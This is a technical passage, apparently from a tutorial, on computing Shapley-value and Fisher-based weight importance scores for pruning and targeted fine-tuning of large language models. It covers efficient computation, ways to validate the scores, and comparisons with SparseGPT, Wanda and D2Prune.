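The simplest program computes the full gradient for one text, multiplies it by the weights, sums over each block and updates the totals. The structure of a matrix multiplication allows a faster version. Suppose that a matrix *W* turns the input $x_t$ at token *t* into the output $z_t=Wx_t$, and let $d_t$ be the gradient of the text's loss with respect to that output. The gradient of *W* is the sum of $d_tx_t^{\top}$ over the tokens, so the block's sum is

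$$A_n=\sum_t d_t\cdot z_t$$

The forward and backward passes already compute $z_t$ and $d_t$, so $A_n$ takes only one extra dot product per token. This is a special case of the ghost dot product, which Chen and colleagues use in DualSFT to take the dot product of each training text's gradient with a fixed vector without storing the gradient. They use another matrix *U* in place of *W*.

The steps below are for Llama 2 7B and 256 texts of 2,048 tokens. The times are extrapolated from H100 measurements by Luo and colleagues, assuming that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Real code will be slower.

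1. Load the model in 16-bit numbers (14 GB) and set up a 32-bit running total for every weight, starting at zero (28 GB).
2. Run a text through the model and keep the input and output of every weight matrix at every token. This takes about 0.05 seconds and 9 GB.
3. Add up the loss over the text's tokens and run the backward pass, which takes about 0.1 seconds and produces $d_t$ for one matrix after another.
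4. For each matrix, sum $d_t\cdot z_t$ over the tokens to get $A_n$. This is one number per matrix, or 224 per text, and takes almost no time.
5. Multiply the matrix's gradient by $A_n/2-1$ and add the result to the running totals. The program can then discard the gradient, so it never holds more than one matrix's gradient (0.18 GB).
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other texts. All 256 take about 40 seconds.
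7. Multiply each total by its weight and divide by the number of tokens. The scores overwrite the totals, so they need no new memory.
8. Find the cut-off score and save the parameter mask, which takes one bit per weight (0.9 GB). A histogram of the scores is enough to find the cut-off without sorting seven billion numbers.

Peak memory use is a little over 50 GB, which fits on one 80 GB H100. Memory and time grow in proportion to model size. A model with 175 billion weights needs 700 GB for the running totals alone, so engineers have to spread them over several chips.

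Steps 4 and 5 also work for several texts at once. The program calculates a separate $A_n$ for each text in the batch and multiplies the output gradients at that text's tokens by that text's multiplier. One matrix multiplication then sums over the batch, as in ordinary training.

A few changes adapt the procedure to choices from earlier in the work:

- To use the true Fisher instead of the empirical Fisher, which can be badly wrong when the model's predictions are poor, the program needs a second backward pass with labels drawn from the model. The first-order part still needs the real tokens. This adds about two thirds to the running time.
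- To treat every token position as a separate sample, the program gives each position its own multiplier, $d_t\cdot z_t/2-1$. There are then 524,288 samples instead of 256, with no extra backward passes. This drops the products between positions, as the common variant of K-FAC does, but avoids K-FAC's assumption that inputs and output gradients are unrelated.
- To weight the interactions by a known sparsity *s* instead of by a half, the program uses the multiplier $sA_n-1$ and adds $\frac{1}{2}-s$ times the average of $a_{n,i}^2$. The squares need a second running total per weight.

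The block can also be the whole model, but then $A_n$ is not known until the backward pass reaches the first layer, which is too late to weight the gradients of the later layers. A second backward pass is therefore needed, on a loss in which text *n* is weighted by $A_n/2-1$. Any training framework can do this without special code, but it takes twice as long. Including interactions between weights in different layers may not be worth the extra time, because the second-order approximation can get their sign wrong.

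Exact second derivatives take much more computation. Ilin (2025), in *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)*, describes how to estimate the diagonal of a language model's Hessian from many Hessian-vector products. The standard estimator draws a random vector *r* of +1s and −1s, computes *Hr*, and multiplies each entry by the matching entry of *r*. For the two-weight Hessian used earlier, with diagonal entries 4 and 2 and an off-diagonal entry of 3, the vector (1, 1) gives (7, 5) and the vector (1, −1) gives (1, −1). Their average is (4, 2), the correct diagonal. With random vectors, the off-diagonal entries cancel only on average, so a weight with millions of interactions needs many products, and each takes longer to compute than a gradient.

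### Squaring the gradient of a whole batch

Training code usually returns one gradient per batch, averaged over the texts. A matrix built from these batch gradients differs from the Fisher matrix, which is built from the gradient of each text separately.

Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of *B* texts drawn independently. The outer product $\bar g\bar g^{\top}$ contains $B^2$ products of one text's gradient with another's, divided by $B^2$. In *B* of them, a text meets itself, and these average to *F*. In the other *B*(*B* − 1), two different texts meet, and these average to the outer product of the mean gradient *g* with itself. The expected result is

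$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bar g\bar g^{\top}\right]=\frac{1}{B}F+\left(1-\frac{1}{B}\right)gg^{\top}$$

With one text per batch, this is the Fisher matrix. With 64 texts, the Fisher matrix has a weight of 1.6% and $gg^{\top}$ has a weight of 98.4%.

The size of the error depends on how the gradients vary. Suppose two weights both have a Fisher value of 1.01. The gradient of the first weight averages 0.1 over the texts, with a standard deviation of 1, and the gradient of the second averages zero. Averaging the gradients over batches of 64 texts and then squaring gives an expected value of 0.0256 for the first and 0.0158 for the second, so the first appears to have 1.6 times as much curvature. With batches of 1,024, it appears to have 11 times as much.

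This matters even more for the blockwise score. For large batches, the second-order part tends to $\frac{1}{2}\theta_ig_i$ times the block's sum of $\theta_jg_j$. That sum is the same for every weight in the block, so the second-order part only rescales the first-order scores. If both texts in the three-weight example go into one batch, the scores are −0.0825, −0.124 and −0.0825, which is 0.825 times the first-order part, and they no longer contain information about which weights cancel each other. If the block's sum is greater than 2, the scaling factor is negative and the ranking inside the block reverses.

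*The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) avoids the problem by squaring each calibration sample's gradient before averaging, which gives the correct diagonal of the empirical Fisher. The multipliers in steps 4 and 5 do the equivalent for the blockwise version at any batch size. If the labels come from the model, the mean gradient is zero, so multiplying the batch result by *B* is enough. Someone who has only batch gradients can also solve the formula for *F*. For the first of the two weights above, 64 × 0.0256 − 63 × 0.01 recovers 1.01, although in practice the subtraction is noisy and can produce negative values.

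Squaring in the right order is not enough to produce a removal score. The Fisher score in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* leaves out the size of the weight, so it measures curvature rather than the damage from setting the weight to zero. *GradMAP* (2026), a method for pruning whole layers, sums the squared gradients of all the weights in a layer, which gives the trace of that layer's Fisher block. The trace leaves out both the sizes of the weights and the interactions between them. The second-order estimate of the loss increase from removing a block is half the average of $A_n^2$, and step 4 already produces $A_n$. In the three-weight example, this is (0.25 + 0.04)/4 = 0.0725, which matches the sum of the blockwise parts.

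### Scores for the update game

The update game needs more preparation, because scoring the weights requires the training step. Chen and colleagues begin DualSFT with a warm-up of one epoch on 5% of the training data. Their preservation loss makes this necessary. Before any training, the model's predictions match the original ones, so the gradient of that loss is zero and gives no information about which weights to protect.

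The warm-up also supplies the curvature estimate. DualSFT uses the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients, the quantity by which Adam divides each step. A Fisher value is instead an average of squares without the root. Adam's average also comes from batch gradients (batches of 64 on the code data), so the batch bias applies to it. The estimate is best seen as a correction fitted to the optimizer rather than a measurement of the loss.

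The program then runs through the training data twice. In the first pass, it adds up the training gradient *G*. It combines *G* with the validation gradient *v* and the curvature estimates *c* into one vector with an entry for every weight:

$$u_i=\eta v_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}c_iG_i$$

The score of weight $i$ is $u_iG_i$. In the earlier two-weight example (*v* = (2, −1), *G* = (3, 1), curvatures 4 and 2, learning rate 0.1), *u* is (0.14, −0.11) and the scores are 0.42 and −0.11, which match the diagonal values found there.

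The second pass is for selecting training texts, so an engineer who wants only a parameter mask can skip it. A text's score is the dot product of *u* with the text's gradient, and the ghost dot product computes this score layer by layer. Storing the whole table of texts and weights would be impractical, because with 10,000 texts and three billion weights it would have 3 × 10^13 entries and need 120 terabytes.

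The vectors *G*, *u* and *c* each have one entry per weight. For Llama 3.2 3B, Chen and colleagues report peak memory use of 28.5 GB during selection and 7.4 GPU-hours for full DualSFT. Three vectors of three billion 32-bit numbers would take up 36 GB, not counting the model, so they presumably used lower-precision numbers or kept some of the vectors outside GPU memory. They note that the calculation can run one block at a time.

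Adding interactions between weights would not take much longer. In the update game, $a_{n,i}$ becomes the weight's training step times its gradient on validation text *n*. The block's sum is $\sum_t d_t\cdot(\Delta x_t)$, where $\Delta$ is the matrix of training steps. Computing $\Delta x_t$ for every matrix takes about as much work as one more forward pass per validation text. Comparing a blockwise DualSFT with the diagonal version would show whether interactions improve the choice of weights to train.

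### Model Shapley

In *Model Shapley* (NeurIPS 2025), Chu, Jiang and colleagues focus on interactions between weights. They argue that most work on importance prunes or probes neurons and features without fully considering how parameters cooperate. A different paper with the same short name, *Model Shapley: Equitable Model Valuation with Black-box Access* (Xu, Lam and colleagues, 2023), values whole models for AI marketplaces.

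The method has four ingredients:

- A second-order approximation of the Shapley value, which makes the calculation feasible for individual parameters.
- Blockwise Fisher information in place of the Hessian.
- Monte Carlo updates from mini-batches. Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples. In older work on Shapley values the samples are usually orders of the players, but a second-order game has a formula for the average over orders, which leaves only the text to sample.
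- A single gradient backpropagation, which the paper's subtitle advertises. Chu and colleagues describe the added computation as modest.

The claim about backpropagation is plausible because one backward pass per batch can produce blockwise scores for every weight, using the gradient-times-weight identity. That identity follows from the definition of the Fisher matrix and is not a description of the paper's algorithm.

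However, an ordinary backward pass on a mini-batch returns the averaged gradient, and a blockwise Fisher matrix built from it has the batch bias. At a batch size of 64, most of the interaction information would be lost, and the scores inside each block would be close to a rescaled gradient-times-weight ranking. Keeping a separate sum $A_n$ for each text avoids this bias and adds almost no computation.

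Chu and colleagues report that their scores make models easier to interpret and lead to more effective compression and parameter-specific fine-tuning. They also propose using the scores for targeted knowledge injection, or adding new information to a model by changing selected parameters. The removal game suits compression and the update game suits injection, so a single ranking is unlikely to be best for both.

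A blockwise score could beat a ranking by weight size just because it contains the gradient, as WAG does, so that comparison can't show whether the interaction terms help. A fair test compares the blockwise score with a diagonal score computed from the same backward passes, texts and labels, so that only the interaction terms differ. These terms could even make pruning worse, because they give redundant weights extra credit, as *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* reports. The diagonal score takes almost no extra time, because at the level of single tokens it can be computed from the squares of $d_t$ and $x_t$. An engineer can produce both rankings in one run and test them before deleting or training anything.

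## Checking the scores before using them

A program with a wrong sign or a missing factor of one half still produces billions of plausible-looking scores. The approximations can also fail without any obvious sign. The quickest tests catch bugs, so it makes sense to run them first and then check whether the scores predict what happens to a real model.

### Exact Shapley values for a few players

If the weights are divided into ten groups and each group is treated as a player, there are only 1,024 coalitions, so a program can evaluate them all. In a quadratic game, each group's score is the sum of its weights' scores.

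The first check compares the scores with exact Shapley values of the surrogate game, and it needs no extra runs of the model. We divide the rows of one weight matrix into ten groups and save, for each text, the sum of $a_{n,i}$ (gradient times weight) in each group. If $A_{n,S}$ is the total for the groups in a coalition *S*, the surrogate payoff of zeroing them is the average over texts of $\frac{1}{2}A_{n,S}^2-A_{n,S}$. The exact Shapley value of each group in this game must equal the sum of its scores up to rounding, so any larger difference is a bug. In the earlier example with two texts and three weights, computing the payoffs of all eight coalitions gives Shapley values of −0.06, −0.12 and −0.0975, which are the blockwise scores. The groups have to lie inside one block. The blockwise score has no interaction terms between blocks, so a test with groups from different blocks would not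 check how the program divides interaction terms.

The second comparison uses the true loss, measured on, say, 32 texts after zeroing each coalition in the real model. At 0.05 seconds per text, all 1,024 coalitions of ten players take 27 minutes. If the players are whole layers, most coalitions remove at least five of them, and the result mainly describes badly damaged models. For pruning, splitting the weights marked for deletion into ten groups works better, because zeroing the largest coalition then gives the pruned model. The program must then compute the scores for this smaller game, with only the marked weights in $A_n$. The scores fail this check if they rank the groups differently from the exact values, or give a negative score to a group that the model clearly needs.

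With more players, we have to sample random orders instead of using the full list. *Neural Payoff Machines* (2022), which trains networks to predict fair divisions of a payoff, compared sampled with exact Shapley values in 1,000 games of each size from five to ten players and found a mean absolute error of 0.0011. The error may be larger for a language model, because it depends on how much a player's contribution varies from one order to the next. It helps to record that variation and compute a standard error, which halves when the number of orders quadruples. For the 224 weight matrices of Llama 2 7B, 100 orders on 32 texts take about ten hours.

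Scores that pass this test are good approximations of Shapley values, but Shapley values may not be the right criterion for pruning. *A Cooperation Index for Model Pruning* reports that they overweight redundant parameters.

### The sum of the scores and the true change in loss

The efficiency property implies that the removal scores of all the weights should add up to the change in loss from zeroing the whole model. With every weight at zero, every logit is zero, so the model gives each token in its vocabulary the same probability. Llama 3-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its loss would be about ln 128,000, or 11.76. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 is 6.14, which is a loss of 1.81, so its scores on that text should add up to about 9.9.

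The scores may be far from the true change in loss, because the surrogate game uses the slope and curvature at the trained weights and assumes that the curvature stays the same all the way to zero. Take the earlier two-token model, with a logit of $\theta$ for token A and 0 for token B, and suppose that $\theta$ = 4 and the text continues with A. The loss is 0.018. Zeroing the weight raises it to ln 2, or 0.693, so the true change is 0.675. The gradient term contributes 0.072 and the curvature term 0.141, for a total of 0.213, less than a third of the true change. The estimate is too low because the model is confident at $\theta$ = 4, where the loss is almost flat, and the loss gets steeper closer to zero.

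The expansion is much more reliable for small changes. Lowering $\theta$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.00189, and the expansion gives the same value to three significant figures. Wang and colleagues rely on this when they score training data step by step, since each training step changes the loss only a little.

Chen and colleagues prove bounds for the update game. The first-order error is at most proportional to the square of the step's length, and the second-order error to its cube. The second bound requires that the Hessian change at a limited rate everywhere between the start and the end of the step. That condition is plausible for a training step but not for a removal, which shrinks the weights to zero. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) prove in *Weight-norm Criticality* that if the loss doesn't depend on the scale of a block of weights, shrinking the block to a fraction $\alpha$ of its size multiplies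 its Hessian by $1/\alpha^2$. Shrinking the weights to a hundredth of their size therefore multiplies the curvature by 10,000. When they shrank such weights in an image classifier, the largest curvature rose rapidly, as the theory predicts.

A mismatch for the whole model is therefore weak evidence about whether the scores can support a 5% deletion. A more useful check is to delete 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the weights and compare the predicted and true changes each time. The prediction should be the surrogate payoff of the deleted set, which takes one more pass over the texts to add up $a_{n,i}$ over the deleted weights in each block. The sum of the deleted weights' Shapley values need not equal this payoff, because efficiency holds only for the full set of players. In the earlier three-weight example with *t* = 0, $\theta_1$ has a score of zero, but deleting it alone raises the loss by 0.5.

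If the predicted and measured changes in loss agree when 1% of the weights are deleted but not when 5% are, one set of scores isn't reliable enough for deleting 5% at once. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) suggests pruning gradually or recomputing the Hessian along the way. The gradient is also rarely zero after some weights are removed. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) starts with the usual assumption that it is zero, then later adds first-order corrections between pruning steps.

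The way the error shrinks also helps to locate a bug. When all the weights are multiplied by 1 − *t*, each halving of *t* reduces the error about eightfold if the gradient is correct and the Hessian is exact. With Fisher information in place of the Hessian, or with no curvature term, the error falls about fourfold. If it only halves, the gradient is wrong. Very small values of *t* are useless because rounding error swamps the change in loss.

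### Blocks whose scale doesn't matter

In an attention layer, each token has a query, a vector that the model compares with vectors from other tokens to decide which of them to use. Some models normalise the queries, which means that they rescale each one to a standard size. Doubling the query matrix *W* then changes nothing in the output, and the loss on every text satisfies $L_n(cW)=L_n(W)$ for any positive *c*. The left side doesn't change with *c*, so its derivative is zero. At *c* = 1, the chain rule gives

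$$0=\frac{d}{dc}L_n(cW)\Big|_{c=1}=\sum_j\theta_jg_{n,j}=A_n$$

Each text's gradient is therefore orthogonal to the block, which *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026) proves in the same way. The blockwise Fisher term for weight *i* is the average of $a_{n,i}A_n$, so it is exactly zero for every weight in the block, for any labels, real or sampled.

For example, suppose a block has weights 3 and 4, and its gradients on two texts are (0.4, −0.3) and (−0.2, 0.15). The values of *a* are then (1.2, −1.2) and (−0.6, 0.6), which sum to zero for each text. The diagonal second-order part is 0.45 for each weight, but the interaction between the weights cancels both parts.

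The blockwise score reduces to $-\theta_ig_i$, minus the gradient times the weight, and these terms also add up to zero over the block. The predicted damage from deleting the whole query matrix is therefore zero. In reality, deleting it sets every query to zero, so each token attends equally to all the tokens it can see.

The exact Hessian is no better for ranking. The gradient at *cW* is the gradient at *W* divided by *c*, and differentiating this at *c* = 1 gives $HW=-g$ for the block. The score with the exact Hessian is then $-\frac{3}{2}\theta_ig_i$, which gives the same ranking as the first-order score. Treating each token position as a separate sample doesn't help either, because the model normalises the query at every position, so $d_t\cdot z_t$ is zero at each one. An engineer can instead use the diagonal score for such a block, or treat each row as its own block, since scaling a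 single row changes the direction of the queries.

You can find these blocks by multiplying one matrix at a time by 1.5 and measuring the loss. If the loss doesn't change, that matrix's second-order scores will be only rounding noise. This failure is easy to miss because the final scores still look normal.

Real models are often only approximately invariant. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that normalisation ignores the scale of its input only when the small constant $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by zero, is negligible. Li (2026), in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, also lists biases and residual connections among the things that break invariance. Li measured the cosine between weights and gradients in 24 matrices of a small GPT model and found average values within a few thousandths of zero. This is weak evidence of invariance, because one of the matrix types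 has about 590,000 weights, and two unrelated vectors of that length typically have a cosine of about 0.001. Rescaling the matrix tests invariance much more directly.

Another symmetry provides a check of the code on ordinary Llama models. Each feed-forward layer multiplies by an "up" matrix and later by a "down" matrix, with only a multiplication by other numbers in between, so doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) calls this a rescale symmetry. Differentiating it shows that $A_n$ must be the same for both matrices on every text, so a program that gives two different values is computing $A_n$ incorrectly.

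### Predicted and realised rankings

Scores can have the wrong magnitudes and still rank weights correctly, and a parameter mask depends only on the ranking. The ranking can be tested by comparing the results predicted from the scores with the measured results for many masks.

Chen and colleagues did this for DualSFT with Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, and Magicoder, a collection of coding exercises. They drew 64 random masks of equal size, spread over the model's layers and modules, and predicted the benefit of each mask by adding up its weights' scores. The scores can be added because the diagonal and first-order versions include no interactions between weights. For each mask, they trained only the weights it selected and measured the fall in validation loss. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and realised orders, which is 1 for a perfect match and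 around 0 for unrelated orders.

| Scores | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | Average of 50, 200 and 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, initial checkpoint | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Diagonal, initial checkpoint | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| First-order, after warm-up | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Diagonal, after warm-up | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

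The best scores ordered a pair of masks correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The four variants ranked in the same order on mathematics data. With only 64 masks, two unrelated rankings would often have a correlation of about 0.13 or −0.13, so the step from 0.21 to 0.30 is less convincing than the others.

The step from 0.49 to 0.79 is large but hard to explain. In the published formula, the ratio of the second-order part of a weight's score to the first-order part is half the learning rate, times the curvature estimate, times the ratio of the training gradient to the validation gradient. The learning rate is 0.00002, and the curvature estimate is the typical size of the weight's gradient, which is normally far below 1 in a model this large. If the two gradients are of similar size, the second-order part is less than 1/100,000 of the first-order part and should barely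 affect the ranking. The code may scale the second-order part differently from the formula. Anyone who reimplements the method should repeat this comparison before crediting the improvement to curvature.

Chen and colleagues also compared the diagonal scores with scores from slices of the full Hessian. The rank correlation was 0.82 at the initial checkpoint and 0.90 after warm-up, when the top 5% of weights in the two rankings overlapped by 89.4%. This suggests that the diagonal approximation does little harm in the update game, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the slices. Some of the agreement is also automatic, because the two scores share their first-order part.

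The predictions get worse with longer training because the scores use gradients from a single checkpoint, and the gradients change as the weights move away from it. Chen and colleagues show that a first-order score changes by at most a constant times the distance the weights move, so the ranking holds only while that change is small compared with the gaps between scores. Magicoder has about 110,000 examples, so a real run of three epochs in batches of 64 takes roughly 5,000 steps if it restricts only the parameters, which is five times the longest test. A run on 10% of the data takes about 500 steps. The real runs also restart from the original weights, whereas the test continues from the checkpoint that supplied the scores.

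Random masks are also a lenient test because each contains about 150 million weights, so errors in individual scores largely cancel in the sum. An engineer would use a mask of the highest-scoring weights, which is unlike any of the 64 and whose scores are the most likely to be overestimates. Including that mask and comparing it with, say, the next-best 5% of weights would be more informative.

Good results for updates don't show that the scores are accurate for the removal game. At this learning rate, a step of Adam moves a weight by about 0.00002, while zeroing a weight of 0.01 moves it 500 times as far. Zeroing also moves the weight towards zero whichever direction the gradient favours, and the curvature may change enormously on the way.

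For removal, a better design is to sort the weights by score, split the list into 20 bands of 5% and zero one band at a time. This takes under five minutes on 256 texts. The true loss should rise from the lowest band to the highest. The scores have failed if zeroing the lowest band, which they predict will help most, does some of the worst damage. Datta and colleagues saw this kind of damage when they deleted the weights with the lowest first-order scores. If the engineer plans to retrain after pruning, the test has to include the retraining, because *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) found that criteria that better preserve the original network don't necessarily produce better networks after fine-tuning.

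### Stability across batches, data sets and seeds

Xu and colleagues describe the scores from their mini-batch method as robust. One can check such a claim by splitting the scoring texts into two halves, scoring the model on each half and comparing the overlap of the resulting masks with the overlap expected by chance. Two random masks that each contain 5% of the weights share about 5% of their entries. Two random masks that each delete half the weights share about 50%, so an overlap of 60% would be poor in that case.

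Noise in the gradient is the main reason for low overlap. Suppose a weight's gradient averages 0.1 over all possible texts, with a standard deviation of 1. With 256 texts, the standard error is 0.06, and the estimated gradient has the wrong sign about 5% of the time. With 128 texts, this rises to about 13%. Using more texts fixes the problem. If that would take too long, ranking whole rows or neurons is safer than ranking single weights.

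DualSFT's masks were fairly stable. When Chen and colleagues redrew the 1,024 validation examples with two other seeds, about 95% of the selected weights stayed the same. When they took half of the examples from one cluster of similar prompts, 91% did. Stable masks required more of the examples that measure the model's existing abilities. Overlap with a mask based on 4,096 such examples was 94% with 2,048 examples and 74% with 256.

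These tests changed only the validation part of the score. The training gradient multiplies every score and came from the same pool of examples each time, which keeps the overlap high. A stricter test would also redraw the warm-up data and the training pool. All the validation sets contained code, so the tests don't measure how much the scores change when the validation data switches from code to ordinary prose, though they should change in that case.

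Shapley values may be more stable than leave-one-out scores, although the evidence comes from scoring training examples rather than parameters. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested whether an example's score keeps its sign when the rest of the data set changes. Leave-one-out scores were not robust to these changes, and Shapley values did significantly better but took more computation. Diagonal parameter scores can't have this advantage, because they equal leave-one-out scores.

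## Pruning with the scores

Once the scores have passed these checks, the program ranks the weights by removal score, sets the lowest-scoring ones to zero until the model reaches the chosen sparsity, and measures how much worse the model has become. The engineer has to decide which weights to rank against each other and how often to recompute the scores.

### From a ranking to a smaller model

Every removal score predicts a change in the model's loss, so one ranking can cover the whole model and remove more weights from the layers that need them least. However, errors in the scores of one matrix can cause the ranking to delete all of that matrix's weights. For example, the scores of a normalised query matrix add up to zero however much the model depends on it, so a global ranking may delete far too much of it. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* notes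 that global pruning takes a lot of computation and has worked poorly on large language models. The usual alternative is to rank the weights within each matrix and delete the same share of every matrix.

One-shot pruning computes the scores once and deletes all the chosen weights in a single step. Repeated pruning deletes some of the weights, recomputes the scores on what is left, and continues. To reach 50% sparsity in five equal rounds, the program deletes 13% of the remaining weights each time. At the speeds estimated earlier, scoring Llama 2 7B takes about 40 seconds, so five rounds take a few minutes. Re-scoring keeps the Taylor expansion close to the current model, and it raises the score of a weight whose backups have just been deleted. Repeated pruning can still miss the best combination, as the layer experiment showed. The program also needs a list of the weights it has already deleted,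 because their scores are exactly zero from then on, which can be low enough for it to count them as new deletions.

The last step is to measure the pruned model's accuracy on tasks and its perplexity on text from a different source than the scoring text. These two measures can rank pruning methods differently. *D2Prune* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues) compares several methods after deleting 70% of the weights of Llama 2 7B. The model pruned with Wanda had a perplexity of 84.9 and an accuracy of 36.7%, while the one pruned with Pruner-Zero had a much worse perplexity of 151.9 but a slightly better accuracy of 38.1%.

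### Why scattered zeros may bring no speed

A GPU multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, and multiplying by zero takes as long as multiplying by any other number. Ding and colleagues removed 37.5% of Llama 2 7B in two ways. Zeroing individual weights with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 13.6 and a response time of 3.31 seconds. Removing 12 of the 32 layers gave a much worse perplexity of 38.1, but the response time fell to 2.21 seconds. With six layers removed, the response time was 2.76 seconds, so each layer takes about 0.09 seconds and the complete model would take about 3.3. The scattered zeros therefore seem to have saved no time.

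The two kinds of pruning also combine well. Removing layers alone to reach 5.5 billion parameters gave a perplexity of 18.9 and a runtime of 2.76 seconds. Using SparseGPT for about a quarter of the pruning and layer removal for the rest reached 4.6 billion parameters, with a perplexity of 18.3 and nearly the same speed.

Nvidia's recent GPUs can speed up computation for one regular pattern, called 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring weights in a row are zero. *Pruning-aware Shapley values estimation for Large Language Models nonuniform semistructured pruning* (Marini, 2026), a bachelor thesis from Leiden University, explains that the chip stores only the two remaining values and a two-bit position for each. With 16-bit weights, that takes 36 bits instead of 64. In theory, matrix multiplication can run up to twice as fast, but the real gain is smaller because a model also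 does other work and is often limited by how fast data arrives from memory.

Any score for single weights can produce 2:4 sparsity, because the program deletes the two lowest-scoring weights in each group of four. The restriction hurts quality, though. Marini used Wanda to choose the weights and measured a perplexity of 11.55 for Llama 2 7B with 2:4 sparsity everywhere. The non-uniform pruning paper reports 6.77 when Wanda could remove any half of the weights in a matrix. Both sources give 5.47 for the original model.

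### Deleting a weight and correcting the others

The removal game assumes that the surviving weights stay as they are. Optimal Brain Surgeon, the 1993 successor to Optimal Brain Damage, instead adjusts them to make up for each deletion. It looks for the set of changes $\delta$ that raises the loss least, provided that weight *i* ends at zero:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta_i=-\theta_i$$

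Xiong and colleagues give the solution, which uses the inverse of the Hessian:

$$\delta=-\frac{\theta_i}{(H^{-1})_{ii}}H^{-1}e_i,\qquad\text{increase in loss}=\frac{\theta_i^2}{2(H^{-1})_{ii}}$$

Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position *i* and zeros elsewhere, so $H^{-1}e_i$ is column *i* of the inverse. Suppose two weights both equal 1, and $H$ has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal positions. Zeroing only the first weight raises the loss by 1. The inverse has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and −1 in both off-diagonal positions, so the formula also changes the second weight from 1 to 2, and the loss rises by only 0.5.

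Correcting the surviving weights after a deletion can reverse a Shapley ranking. In the earlier three-weight example with *t* = 2, the first two weights must add up to 2, and they got the highest scores. But if the surviving weights can be corrected, deleting one of these two doesn't increase the loss, because the other can move from 1 to 2. Deleting the lowest-scoring weight still increases the loss by 0.2, since no other weight can compensate for it. Scores computed without correction may therefore be a poor guide for pruning methods that use it.

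The Hessian of a whole language model is too large to invert, so SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) works on one weight matrix at a time and replaces the model's loss with the error in that matrix's output. If *W* is the original matrix, $\hat W$ the pruned one and *X* the matrix's inputs from the calibration text, the error is $\lVert WX-\hat WX\rVert^2$. The original weights give an error of zero, which is the minimum, so the gradient there is exactly zero and doesn't have to be assumed to be. Apart from a constant factor, the Hessian for every row of weights is $XX^{\top}$, which has one row and one column per input dimension. In Llama 2 7B, it is 4,096 × 4,096 for six of the seven weight matrices in each layer and 11,008 × 11,008 for the seventh, the "down" matrix of the feed-forward layer. A GPU can invert both.

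Of the two Kronecker factors, SparseGPT keeps only the input factor and weights all outputs equally. It needs no backward pass, but it doesn't account for how much an error in a given output affects the model's predictions.

### Wanda and its Shapley counterpart

Wanda (Sun et al., 2023) is simpler still. It ranks each weight by its absolute value times the Euclidean norm of the inputs it multiplies, and it does not adjust the remaining weights after pruning. It is a good baseline for a Shapley score because it is also a diagonal score for the same output error.

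In one row of a weight matrix, weight *i* adds $c_i=\theta_ix_i$ to the output $y=\sum_ic_i$ at a given token. Removing a set of weights changes the output by the sum of their contributions, and the error is the square of that sum. Removing weight *i* alone gives an error of $c_i^2$, and summing this over the tokens gives the square of its Wanda score. Because the error is exactly quadratic, the weight's Shapley value is exactly $c_iy$ summed over the tokens. Computing it takes one forward pass and no Taylor approximation.

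Suppose that three weights contribute 3, −2 and 1 at a single token, so the output is 2. The squared Wanda scores are 9, 4 and 1. The Shapley values are 6, −4 and 2, which add up to the squared output. If one weight is deleted, Wanda removes the third, with a squared error of 1, while the Shapley ranking removes the second, with a squared error of 4. The second weight partly cancels the other two, which lowers its average contribution over removal orders, but removing it while they remain still changes the output by 2.

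A parameter score computed from the full model can improve on Wanda by using the gradient and curvature of the model's loss, instead of one weight matrix's output error, and by including interactions between weights. Outperforming Wanda does not by itself show which of these helped.

### Results at 50% and 70% sparsity

Xiong and colleagues presented D2Prune at AAAI 2026 and reran the older methods. They took calibration text from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each cell gives perplexity, then average zero-shot accuracy across tasks.

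| Method | Llama 2 7B, 50% | Llama 2 7B, 70% | Llama 3 8B, 50% | Llama 3 8B, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.12, 64.4% | 5.12, 64.4% | 5.54, 68.4% | 5.54, 68.4% |
| SparseGPT | 6.52, 60.4% | 29.62, 44.8% | 8.56, 63.1% | 38.85, 43.6% |
| Wanda | 6.44, 60.5% | 84.92, 36.7% | 9.06, 61.0% | 114.30, 37.1% |
| Pruner-Zero | 6.43, 59.3% | 151.92, 38.1% | 8.52, 60.3% | 280.33, 36.2% |
| D2Prune | 6.36, 61.1% | 21.10, 48.0% | 8.34, 63.6% | 33.37, 44.8% |

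At 50% sparsity the methods perform similarly. On Llama 2 7B, the best and worst perplexities differ by only 2.5%. At 70%, the two methods that correct the surviving weights, SparseGPT and D2Prune, perform much better than the others, though every model in the 70% column has lost much of its ability. Larger models are harmed less by pruning. When SparseGPT deleted half of the weights of Llama 2 70B, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 71.4%.

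D2Prune changes SparseGPT in two ways. It models the difference between the calibration inputs and later inputs as a constant rescaling, and it corrects the attention matrices selectively. Xiong and colleagues found that correcting all of them flattens the model's attention, which normally concentrates on a few important tokens, so they search for the combination of corrected and uncorrected matrices that gives the lowest perplexity. Pruning by Shapley scores would have to compete with methods like this, but it could also use SparseGPT's correction, because choosing which weights to delete and correcting the rest are separate steps.

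### Setting the sparsity of each block

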